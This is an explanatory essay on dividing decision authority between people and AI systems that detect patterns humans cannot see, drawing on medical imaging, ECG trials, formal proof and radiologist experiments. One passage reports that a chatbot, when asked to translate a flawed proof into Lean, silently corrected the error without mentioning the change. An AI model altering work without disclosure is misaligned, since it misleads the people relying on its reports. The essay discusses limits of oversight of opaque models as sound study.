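# Who should have the final say when AI systems detect patterns that people cannot perceive

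## What does it mean for an AI system to see what people cannot, and what is the final say?

Some AI systems detect patterns in data that trained people cannot detect unaided. Most well-documented cases come from medicine, where a system may report a disease, a risk or a personal trait from an image that looks unremarkable to a specialist. Someone then has to decide whether to act on the report. The specialist is trained and licensed but cannot confirm the finding by looking at the image. The system may have a better record on that task, but it usually has no information about the patient beyond the image. How to divide authority between them is a question for economics, law and political philosophy as well as engineering.

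An early and much-studied case involves photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017 preprint, journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on images from 284,335 patients. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Training means running an image through it, comparing the output with the recorded answer, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. Nobody specifies which features of the image to use. The networks estimated a patient's age with an average error of 3.26 years and distinguished men from women with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that, given one random photograph of a man and one of a woman, there was a 97% chance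 that the network would give the man's photograph the higher score for "male", compared with 50% for guessing.

Eye doctors cannot tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists a hundred pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and asked them to pick the male. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and 31 people with no experience of retinal images did equally badly. The AUC measures the probability of choosing correctly from such a pair, so the doctors' 0.52 is roughly comparable with the network's 0.97, although the photographs were different.

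Later work confirms the ability, though accuracy varies considerably. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) describes a newly trained network that got 82.9% of cases right. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.80 in a mixed population of clinic patients. The amount of training data also matters. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with AUCs ranging from 0.97 for Poplin's, trained on about 1.8 million images, to 0.60 for one trained on 2,170.

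### Missed, teachable and hidden patterns

"The machine sees what people cannot" covers three different situations, and they put very different demands on whoever has to approve the output.

Sometimes an AI system detects a pattern that a person missed but could have found with more time or attention. A clinician interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* recalled an AI program that caught a small subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and its outer covering, after the radiologist had missed it. Radiologists can normally see such a bleed when they go back to the marked spot, so an alert colleague could probably have caught it too.

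Other patterns escape even a patient expert until someone describes them. The 2023 experiment produced an example. Delavari and colleagues had trained a small network to tell male from female retinas, and they studied pictures of what it responded to. From these they drew up 14 guesses about how the sexes might differ. Nine held up on a fresh set of photographs, and five of those held up on another. For example, male eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels, and a darker area around the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers then taught the cues to the ophthalmologists in a session of about 15 minutes. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the novices reached 66.2%, so years of reading retinal images gave no advantage. The paper compares this with older research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, which professionals took years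 to learn but beginners picked up quickly once told which feature to look at. On this account, the difficulty with a teachable pattern lies in finding the cue rather than applying it.

But 66% is far below 97%. The trained doctors did about as well as the small network that had supplied the cues (its AUC was 0.66 on one collection of photographs and 0.73 on another), so they may have learned most of what that network used. Larger networks evidently use something more, which nobody has been able to describe. To look for it, Dieck and colleagues covered parts of each photograph with grey squares and recorded how the network's score changed. The optic disc mattered in 80% of the images they examined, and the centre of the macula, the area of sharpest vision, in about half. They then marked both structures by hand in 15,000 photographs and found that size and distance barely separated the sexes.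 They also suspected an effect of the second X chromosome, so they tested the network on 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have only one. It classified 33 of them as female, and they rejected the idea. The angle between certain veins did differ between the sexes, but 210 people who learned that cue in an online quiz and practised on 50 images with feedback averaged 54%. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the remaining features are "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

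A hidden pattern is one that people cannot see even when they know where to look. The heat maps that often accompany medical AI outputs do not help much, because they mark a region without showing what in it matters.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on images from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Radiologists generally believe this is impossible. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61 at best. The information was not confined to one region of the image, and the networks usually did nearly as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. They still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists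 among the authors could not tell they were X-rays.

Some of that signal may come from how the image was taken rather than from the body. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* whose title reports that acquisition parameters, meaning the way staff and equipment take the picture, influence the recognition of race. Gichoya and colleagues had found that models could still predict race when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital, which suggests that such differences explain at most part of the signal. The doubt matters to anyone reviewing an output, because a person who can see neither pattern cannot tell whether the system is using one in human tissue or one in how a clinic sets its machines.

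Trained people cannot detect either teachable or hidden patterns unaided, so both count as beyond human perception. Further research can move a pattern from one category to the other, as it did with part of the retinal signal between 2017 and 2023.

### Why approval is hard when the pattern is hidden

A reviewer who missed a pattern can check for it by looking again. If the pattern is teachable, the reviewer can check for it after learning the cue. If it is hidden, looking reveals nothing, so a reviewer who approves the AI's finding is deferring, which means adopting another's judgement because of its source, without settling the question oneself.

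Such approval cannot improve accuracy if it has no connection with whether an answer is right. If a network answers a yes-or-no question correctly 83% of the time, roughly the rate that Dieck and colleagues reported, a reviewer who approves everything leaves the accuracy at 83%. One who reverses every tenth answer, in effect at random, lowers it to about 76%, because most of the reversed answers were correct. The reviewer can add something only by using information from outside the image. This may be a fact about the case that the system was not given, such as an earlier operation on the eye, or it may be the system's record on earlier cases. Both can be valuable, but neither is a second reading of the same evidence.

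The danger is greatest when the hidden pattern is one that nobody wanted the system to use. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the X-ray study, tested for such a pattern. The researchers took a network trained to detect disease, froze everything it had learned, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal representation of each X-ray. The new layer did so with an AUC of 0.86, which showed that the disease network also carried information about race. This test cannot show whether the network's diagnoses depend on that information. But *Reading Race* argues that if a model did use race to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist with the same images would have no way of noticing, and it judges human oversight to be "of limited use" against the problem.

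### Prediction and decision

A reviewer who accepts a finding still has to decide what to do about it, because a prediction only describes what is the case or how likely it is. For example, a system might estimate a 15% chance that a lung nodule, a small rounded spot on a chest scan, is cancer. Whether to do a biopsy, which here means taking a tissue sample with a needle, also depends on the possible harms and on the patient. The needle can collapse the lung, and waiting for a repeat scan can give a cancer time to grow. Patients differ in how well they would withstand either and in which they fear more.

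Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *L* the harm of not biopsying a cancer, and *H* the harm of a needless biopsy. A biopsy has the lower expected harm when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *L*). If not biopsying a cancer is nine times as harmful as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 10%, so a biopsy is the better choice for a nodule with a 15% probability of cancer. For a frail patient the ratio might be only three to one, which raises the threshold to 25% and makes waiting the better choice for the same nodule. These ratios are invented, but the decision requires some ratio, and it cannot be read from a scan.

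Research on automation has long separated detecting a pattern from deciding what to do about it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) draws on an older scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that divides automated work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. Clinicians encounter the gap between detection and decision in practice. A dermatologist interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* described software that circles so many small changes in a patient's moles that staff switch it off and compare the pictures themselves. The software detected the changes but didn't help staff judge which ones mattered.

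Seeing patterns that people cannot is a reason to let an AI system make the prediction, but letting it make the decision requires a further argument about whose weighing of harms should count. In practice, people easily confuse the two, because a system that outputs "refer" or "do not refer" applies a threshold, and whoever set that threshold has already done some of the weighing.

### Formal and real authority

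The final say is the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's approval. Hospital rules usually give it to a doctor, but they don't by themselves determine how much the doctor controls in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. They studied superiors and subordinates in firms, and Athey, Bryan and Gans have since applied the idea to cases where one party is an AI system. Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who has the right to choose among projects but knows little about them will tend to approve what a well-informed subordinate proposes. They list overload and urgency, both familiar in busy radiology departments, among the conditions that shift real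 authority to subordinates.

Control over the options works in a similar way. Suppose a scan shows eleven nodules, and the software displays the three with the highest scores beside a menu of two choices, biopsy or a repeat scan in three months. The radiologist chooses freely from the menu and signs, but nobody has considered the other eight nodules or the option of leaving all eleven alone. The software, together with the engineers and managers who set the cut-off and wrote the menu, has determined most of the outcome, although none of them has the right to decide for this patient.

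Zheng and colleagues make the same point about AI in scientific research, and they add a test for when human approval is meaningful. The person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Where these conditions fail, approval may become a formality, and the person who gives it may be blamed for outcomes they could not control. The framework is conceptual and is not backed by an experiment, but its conditions are reasonable. A hidden pattern undermines the first condition, because the reviewer learns nothing from inspecting the image. The other two can still hold if the hospital allows time for a further test and does not penalise doctors who disagree with the software.

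Interviews with people who work alongside such systems suggest that the right to decide, control and blame sometimes fall to different parties. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) spoke to 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors described AI as an assistant and said that they made the final call. In the banks, automated underwriting software approved or refused loans, and employees who had not made the decision had to explain it to the customer. In management, everyone came to expect staff to follow the output of scheduling or hiring software. Lee, Lee and Mutlu call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers must still give reasons for a decision and bear its consequences after authority has moved to the system. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that it happens in ordinary workplaces,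 with software that need not detect anything beyond human perception.

### The basic arrangements

There are five basic ways to divide the final say between a person and a system.

- The machine advises and a person decides, as in the heart-imaging services described in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, where clinicians who disagreed with the software treated patients according to their own reading.
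- The machine filters cases, so that its sorting determines which ones people look at first or at all; *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* counts software that triages scans for blood clots in the lung among the tools already in routine use.
- Either side may veto, which means that an action goes ahead only if the person and the system both favour it.
- A party may challenge, in which case the decision stands unless someone entitled to object, such as a refused borrower, has it reopened and changed.
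- The machine decides alone, as in the screening of diabetic patients for eye disease, where EyeWiki's *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* dates the first autonomous systems in clinical use to 2018.

Real institutions mix these arrangements. Autonomous triage, which researchers have proposed for mammograms, combines filtering with deciding alone, because the system decides the clear cases itself and sends the rest to people. Even the diabetic screening system decides only whether a patient goes on to a specialist. A doctor examines the eyes of the patients it refers, but perhaps nobody examines the others until their next screening, so the machine's final say matters most for the patients it clears.

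Choosing between the arrangements raises two questions. The first is which gives better decisions, meaning fewer missed cancers, needless biopsies or bad loans. We can answer that by comparing outcomes. The second is which gives decisions that people have reason to accept, including the people who lose by them. A borrower could accept that the underwriting software predicts default better than any banker and still object that no one at the bank can give the reasons for the refusal or change it. That objection concerns legitimacy, the right to make decisions that others should accept as binding even when they think them mistaken. Neither a lower error rate nor the signature of someone who could not check or refuse the finding obviously answers it.

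## How can a finding be checked when no person can see it?

People can check a finding without seeing the pattern behind it if they have another way to learn the answer. Nobody can see a person's sex in a retinal photograph, for example, but anyone with the clinic's records can easily check whether a neural network identified it correctly. Checking a prediction of an undiagnosed disease may require a further test or a wait of several years, and in some cases there is no other way to learn the answer.

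### Confirming with a second test

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find disturbed rhythms and signs of damage, but they cannot tell from it how strongly the heart pumps. The standard measure of pumping is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves with each beat. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, measures it directly. Weak pumping is common and treatable but often goes undiagnosed because the early symptoms are vague (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*).

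Researchers at the Mayo Clinic used ultrasound scans both to train an AI system and to check it. For *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), they paired ECGs with ultrasound results from 44,959 patients and trained a network to identify patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. On 52,870 other patients, the network reached an AUC of 0.93.

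A good score on stored data does not show that the finding helps anyone in a clinic. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which tested for that benefit with 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned whole teams to the alert group or the comparison group, so that a doctor who received alerts about some patients would not start treating the comparison patients differently. The software read every ECG in both groups, but only the 181 clinicians in the alert group received the results, while the other 177 worked as usual.

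*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a companion study of the clinicians' views, reports that clinicians received an email suggesting an echocardiogram after a positive result, and further emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that the decision stayed with the clinician throughout.

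The trial covered 22,641 adults with no known heart failure. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the other, or about five extra diagnoses per thousand people. The effect came from the 6% of patients whom the software flagged:

| Patients with a positive AI result | Alert group | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
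| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| Received a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 19.5% | 14.5% |

If every diagnosis came from one of these scans, about 39% of the flagged patients scanned in the alert group had a weak heart, compared with 38% under usual care. The alerts led doctors to scan more flagged patients, and on this assumption the extra patients were about as likely to be ill as those doctors would have scanned anyway. This is good evidence for a finding that no clinician could see in the ECG.

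Half of the flagged patients in the alert group had no scan, so nobody knows how many of them had a weak heart. If none did, the alert was right for about 20% of flagged patients, and if all did, for about 70%. The trial data alone cannot narrow that range.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), by Tsai, Lin and colleagues, describes a similar trial among hospital inpatients. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, compares the two trials. In the inpatient trial, the alerts mainly prompted doctors to call in a cardiologist, and the scans then found more disease, although the total number of scans did not rise. According to the review, neither trial was designed to show that patients lived longer or felt better.

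A confirming test can also make a correct AI finding look wrong. In the 2019 Mayo study, patients with a positive AI result and a normal ultrasound later developed weak pumping at about four times the rate of patients with a negative AI result. Some of these apparent false alarms were probably early warnings, since the ultrasound measures how the heart pumps today and the ECG may carry traces of a disease that hasn't yet affected pumping. But a defender of the software could use this argument to excuse any false alarm. Later disease counts as evidence for the software only if the researchers say in advance how long they will wait for it to appear, and then count the patients who stay well as errors.

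### Waiting for the outcome

Some findings can't be confirmed by a test, such as a prediction from an ECG that a patient is likely to die soon. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested such a prediction on 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 physicians. They randomly selected the patients for whom the physician would receive the AI report and a warning when the predicted risk was high.

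*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died after 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. That is roughly one fewer death for every 140 patients. Nearly all of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower with the alert (plausible range 10% to 47%). HCPLive (2024), a medical news site, adds that these patients received more intensive care, and that 0.2% of them died of heart causes, compared with 2.4% without the alert. This last reduction is large but imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 99%.

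This trial gives the strongest evidence of benefit among the ECG studies, but it does not show which warnings were correct. When a flagged patient survives after doctors step up treatment, the records look the same whether the treatment prevented a death or the patient was never in danger. Lin and colleagues could measure the benefit only because they compared two large, randomly assigned groups that were alike apart from the alert.

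Researchers can check a finding that no person can see by working backwards from known outcomes, as they have with pancreatic cancer. Most patients are diagnosed too late for surgery, and many had an abdominal scan for another reason a year or two earlier that a radiologist read as normal. In *Radiomics-based Machine-learning Models Can Detect Pancreatic Cancer on Prediagnostic Computed Tomography Scans*, Mukherjee, Patra and colleagues (2022) collected such scans from 155 people, taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis, and added scans from 265 people with a normal pancreas. Their best model used the organ's texture to separate the groups with an AUC of 0.98. Two radiologists who read the same scans averaged 0.66 and often disagreed with each other.

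A year later, Korfiatis, Suman and colleagues (2023) reported a fully automated version in *Automated Artificial Intelligence Model Trained on a Large Data Set Can Detect Pancreas Cancer*. It detected about three quarters of the cancers on scans taken a median of 475 days before diagnosis, and correctly cleared about 90% of the people without cancer.

These studies could check the software because the patients' outcomes were already on file. A hospital that uses it on today's patients doesn't yet know their outcomes, and the cancer is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 people scanned had a hidden cancer, the software would flag 75 of them, along with about 10,000 people without cancer, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. No surgeon would remove a pancreas on that basis. Doctors would order further scans, and if these showed nothing, the patient would have to wait without knowing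 whether they had cancer.

Waiting doesn't reveal every outcome either. People the software clears usually get no further tests, so researchers learn of a missed cancer only if the person falls ill and returns to a hospital that shares its records. Some die of other causes first. Among people the software flags, early treatment may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the finding. Lending has the same gap, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whose outcomes they can observe.

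A hospital has two remedies. It can run the software without showing clinicians its results, then compare the stored results with what happens to patients under ordinary care, as EAGLE did in its comparison group. Or it can give the confirming test to a random sample of people the software cleared, which costs money and exposes some healthy people to a test they don't need. Both work best before the software is widely used, but the hospital also has to keep monitoring it in use because patients and scanners change.

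### Formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can check a result if the proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, in steps small enough to verify mechanically. A reader who trusts the checking program does not have to follow the argument, however long it is and whoever wrote it. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported that the startup Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups. The proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no person had ever fully understood it. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable.

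The largest test of this approach so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came out of an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine says about a third of the results did. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

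A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the papers relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

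Human readers cannot easily fill that gap. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found that only one had been formally verified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A mathematician who cannot follow such a paper is in much the same position as a cardiologist looking at a normal-looking ECG.

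A Lean proof can be valid even when the written argument it was translated from is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They wrote a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but their proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked a chatbot to translate their argument into Lean, it corrected the factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code passed might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

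They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result, a claimed solution from September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One step in the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

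A proof that passes Lean's check establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to confirm that this statement expresses what mathematicians wanted to know. That takes expertise, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so an expert can realistically read it instead of following a thousand pages of proof. This puts the expert in a much better position than a radiologist who signs off on a pattern they cannot see.

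The method does not extend to medicine, because a diagnosis that a particular patient has a weak heart cannot be derived from agreed axioms the way a mathematical theorem can.

### Teaching people the pattern

The retinal experiments showed that researchers can sometimes find a cue in a network and teach it to people, although the trained doctors reached only 66%. A more ambitious attempt involved AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the program had learned concepts that the best players lacked and could learn.

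For each chess position, AlphaZero's network computes a long list of numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. To find concepts, they looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected. They then kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker network got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions after training on examples of the concept. They judged whether it was new by how poorly patterns from human games could account for it.

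Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on several concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in other examples, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or explained them in words. All four players scored 6 to 42 percentage points higher on the final puzzles than on the first ones.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Only four people took part, and each saw only a few dozen puzzles, so one or two lucky answers could noticeably change a player's score. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the task. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would choose, so the players learned to agree with AlphaZero more often. That would be a poor test of whether they were right if AlphaZero's results did not already show how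 strong it is.

In medicine, teaching people the cue helps in a different way, because they can then judge whether it is related to the disease. A doctor who learns that a network uses the branching of blood vessels can compare this with what is known about the eye. If the cue is a label in the corner of the image, the doctor can see at once that something has gone wrong.

### How a hidden shortcut defeats trust

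Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

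The researchers found the likely reason when they trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, which it did correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Radiographers place a small metal marker on or beside the patient to show left and right, and heat maps indicated that the network used these markers, among other traces of how each hospital takes its images. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia when the disease is thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at the other hospital. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every patient from the other hospital would have had an AUC of 0.86.

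Such a network has learned a shortcut, a regularity that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The figure of 0.93 was accurate and came from patients outside the training data, but they were from the same two hospitals, so the shortcut worked on them too. Confirming each patient's result with another test would not have exposed the shortcut, because the network did perform that well within that group. The problem appeared only when the network was moved to another hospital.

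People could see the metal markers once they knew to look. The signal for race that Gichoya and colleagues found in X-rays is harder to deal with, because nobody can see it or crop it out. Suppose doctors at one hospital had often missed a disease in Black patients, and their diagnoses became a network's training data. The network could then learn to give Black patients lower scores for that disease, and a test against the same hospital's records would count its mistakes as correct.

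The remedy is to check the network's answers against something that does not share the fault. Researchers can test the network at hospitals that contributed no training data, compare its error rates between groups of patients, and replace doctors' past diagnoses with a more objective standard, such as a laboratory result or whether the patient later died. Each test can catch a shortcut that nobody can see, but none can rule out every shortcut, because researchers have to guess which hospitals, groups or standards will reveal one.

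### Is a record of reliability enough?

Checking a system's findings against confirming tests and known outcomes gives it a track record. Philosophers disagree about whether that record alone entitles a doctor to act on a finding that nobody can explain.

Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that a finding no person can see can still be checked by testing how accurate it is. Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Many treatments with a convincing explanation have turned out in trials to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than an explanation, and that regulators should demand proven accuracy for a clearly defined use. On this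 view, the ECG software can be trusted for adults like those in the trials but not, for instance, for children.

*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a related position called computational reliabilism. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability includes formal testing, the system's history of success and failure, and the judgement of experts in the field. Durán and Jongsma add that a physician must still consider whether acting on a justified output would be good for the patient.

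Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI systems with human specialists. A patient cannot follow a specialist's full reasoning without years of training, yet can reasonably rely on it, even when the stakes are high. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so opaque AI may be acceptable if its trustworthiness can be established another way. She adds that the most powerful systems tend to be the hardest to understand, so strictly requiring explanations would keep them out of fields such as health, where they could do the most good.

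The comparison with specialists is helpful but incomplete. A patient cannot check a cardiologist's reasoning, but another cardiologist can, and may testify against the first if something goes wrong. When a system detects a pattern people cannot perceive, no second expert can follow the reasoning, so people have to check the finding against the system's record instead.

Critics raise two other objections, one of which concerns what goes into a decision. Robbins, whose 2019 argument Ross discusses, holds that opaque systems should not be used where a decision could seriously harm someone, because nobody can make sure that the decision does not rest on something improper, such as race. Pneumonia detection shows that this worry is realistic. A system's record might show that it makes more errors for one group, but two groups can have equal error rates even if the system uses race in some individual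 cases.

The other objection is that doctors owe patients an explanation. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that patients need to understand the reasons for a recommendation to make an informed choice. A doctor who can say only that the software is usually right can't give those reasons. London's examples suggest a partial reply, since patients decide whether to take lithium based on its known benefits and risks. But those benefits and risks are known from people who took the drug, whereas a flag on a scan is about this particular patient, who may want to know the reason for it.

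For medical findings, the defenders of reliability seem to have the stronger argument, as long as the system's record comes from patients and equipment like those at hand and is measured against a standard of truth that does not repeat old mistakes. The pneumonia detector's record was impressive but did not meet these conditions. An explanation can help expose such a failure, but a heat map cannot replace a test at another hospital. Courts and public offices may owe people reasons on separate grounds, however accurate their predictions are.

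### Which check suits which pattern

When a person has merely missed a visible pattern, the best and easiest check is to look again at the place the system marked. A confirming test is worth ordering only if doubt remains.

When a pattern can be taught, it makes sense to teach it to reviewers, because they can then check individual cases and judge whether the cue is a plausible sign of disease. But they can confirm only the part of the pattern that the lesson covered. After the lesson, ophthalmologists picked the male eye from a pair about 66% of the time, whereas the best network's AUC of 0.97 means it ranks about 97% of such pairs correctly. A doctor therefore has no grounds for overruling that network merely because the known cues point the other way.

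When no person can see a pattern, only a confirming test can quickly settle an individual case, and the test's value depends on how much risk and discomfort it brings the patient. An ultrasound of the heart is painless, so a clinic can follow up many alerts that turn out to be wrong, but a biopsy of the pancreas carries real risks. Where no acceptable test exists, known outcomes can establish how often the system is right, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. When the finding is instead an argument too long or obscure for anyone to follow, formal proof can check it, but only if someone can state the claim in a formal language.

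The hardest case is therefore one in which the software flags a patient for pancreatic cancer, every radiologist thinks the scan looks normal, and follow-up scans are clear. The doctor can tell the patient how accurate the software has been in the past and offer another scan in a few months, but no one can yet say whether the software was right about this patient.

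## Do decisions improve when a person can overrule the machine?

Experts can make worse decisions with an AI system than without it, even when the system has a better record than they do, experiments show. A doctor who can overrule the system has its output in addition to all the information they had before. If they weighed all of this correctly, they would, on average, decide at least as well as without the system, but people often weigh it badly.

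### What radiologists did with an AI system's predictions

The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, revised in November 2025. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities and recommended whether to treat or follow up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

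In the experiment's four conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system had been trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the history was contextual information, meaning information about a case that a person has but the system was not given. Such information can change a diagnosis. A cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

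One group of radiologists read X-rays from different patients in each condition. A second group read the same patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier readings. A third group read each X-ray first without the AI prediction and then with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could see how each radiologist's estimate for the same X-ray changed.

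To judge accuracy, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to read every case with the patient's history. They counted an abnormality as present if the five gave it an average probability above 50%. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so expert opinion was the best standard available, and the results held under several other definitions. But a correct finding by the AI system could not be counted as correct if none of the five radiologists could see it. We can therefore learn from the experiment how people combine their judgement with a machine's, but much less about how often the machine is right about patterns that people cannot see.

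By this standard, the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the system's reached 0.88, which would beat 86% of them, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the system's did not. Yet when the radiologists saw the system's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the system's but on average came no closer to the panel's. Access to clinical history did reduce the average gap between their estimates and the panel's, by 4%.

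The average includes both gains and losses. The predictions helped when the system gave a near-zero probability of an abnormality, and they helped radiologists who had been unsure. They did harm when the system gave a probability somewhere in the middle, and when the radiologist had already confidently ruled the abnormality out.

Distrust does not seem to explain the result. The radiologists had seen figures on the system's accuracy and fifty examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards considered it inaccurate. About 60% had used AI tools before. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

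### Underweighting the machine and counting evidence twice

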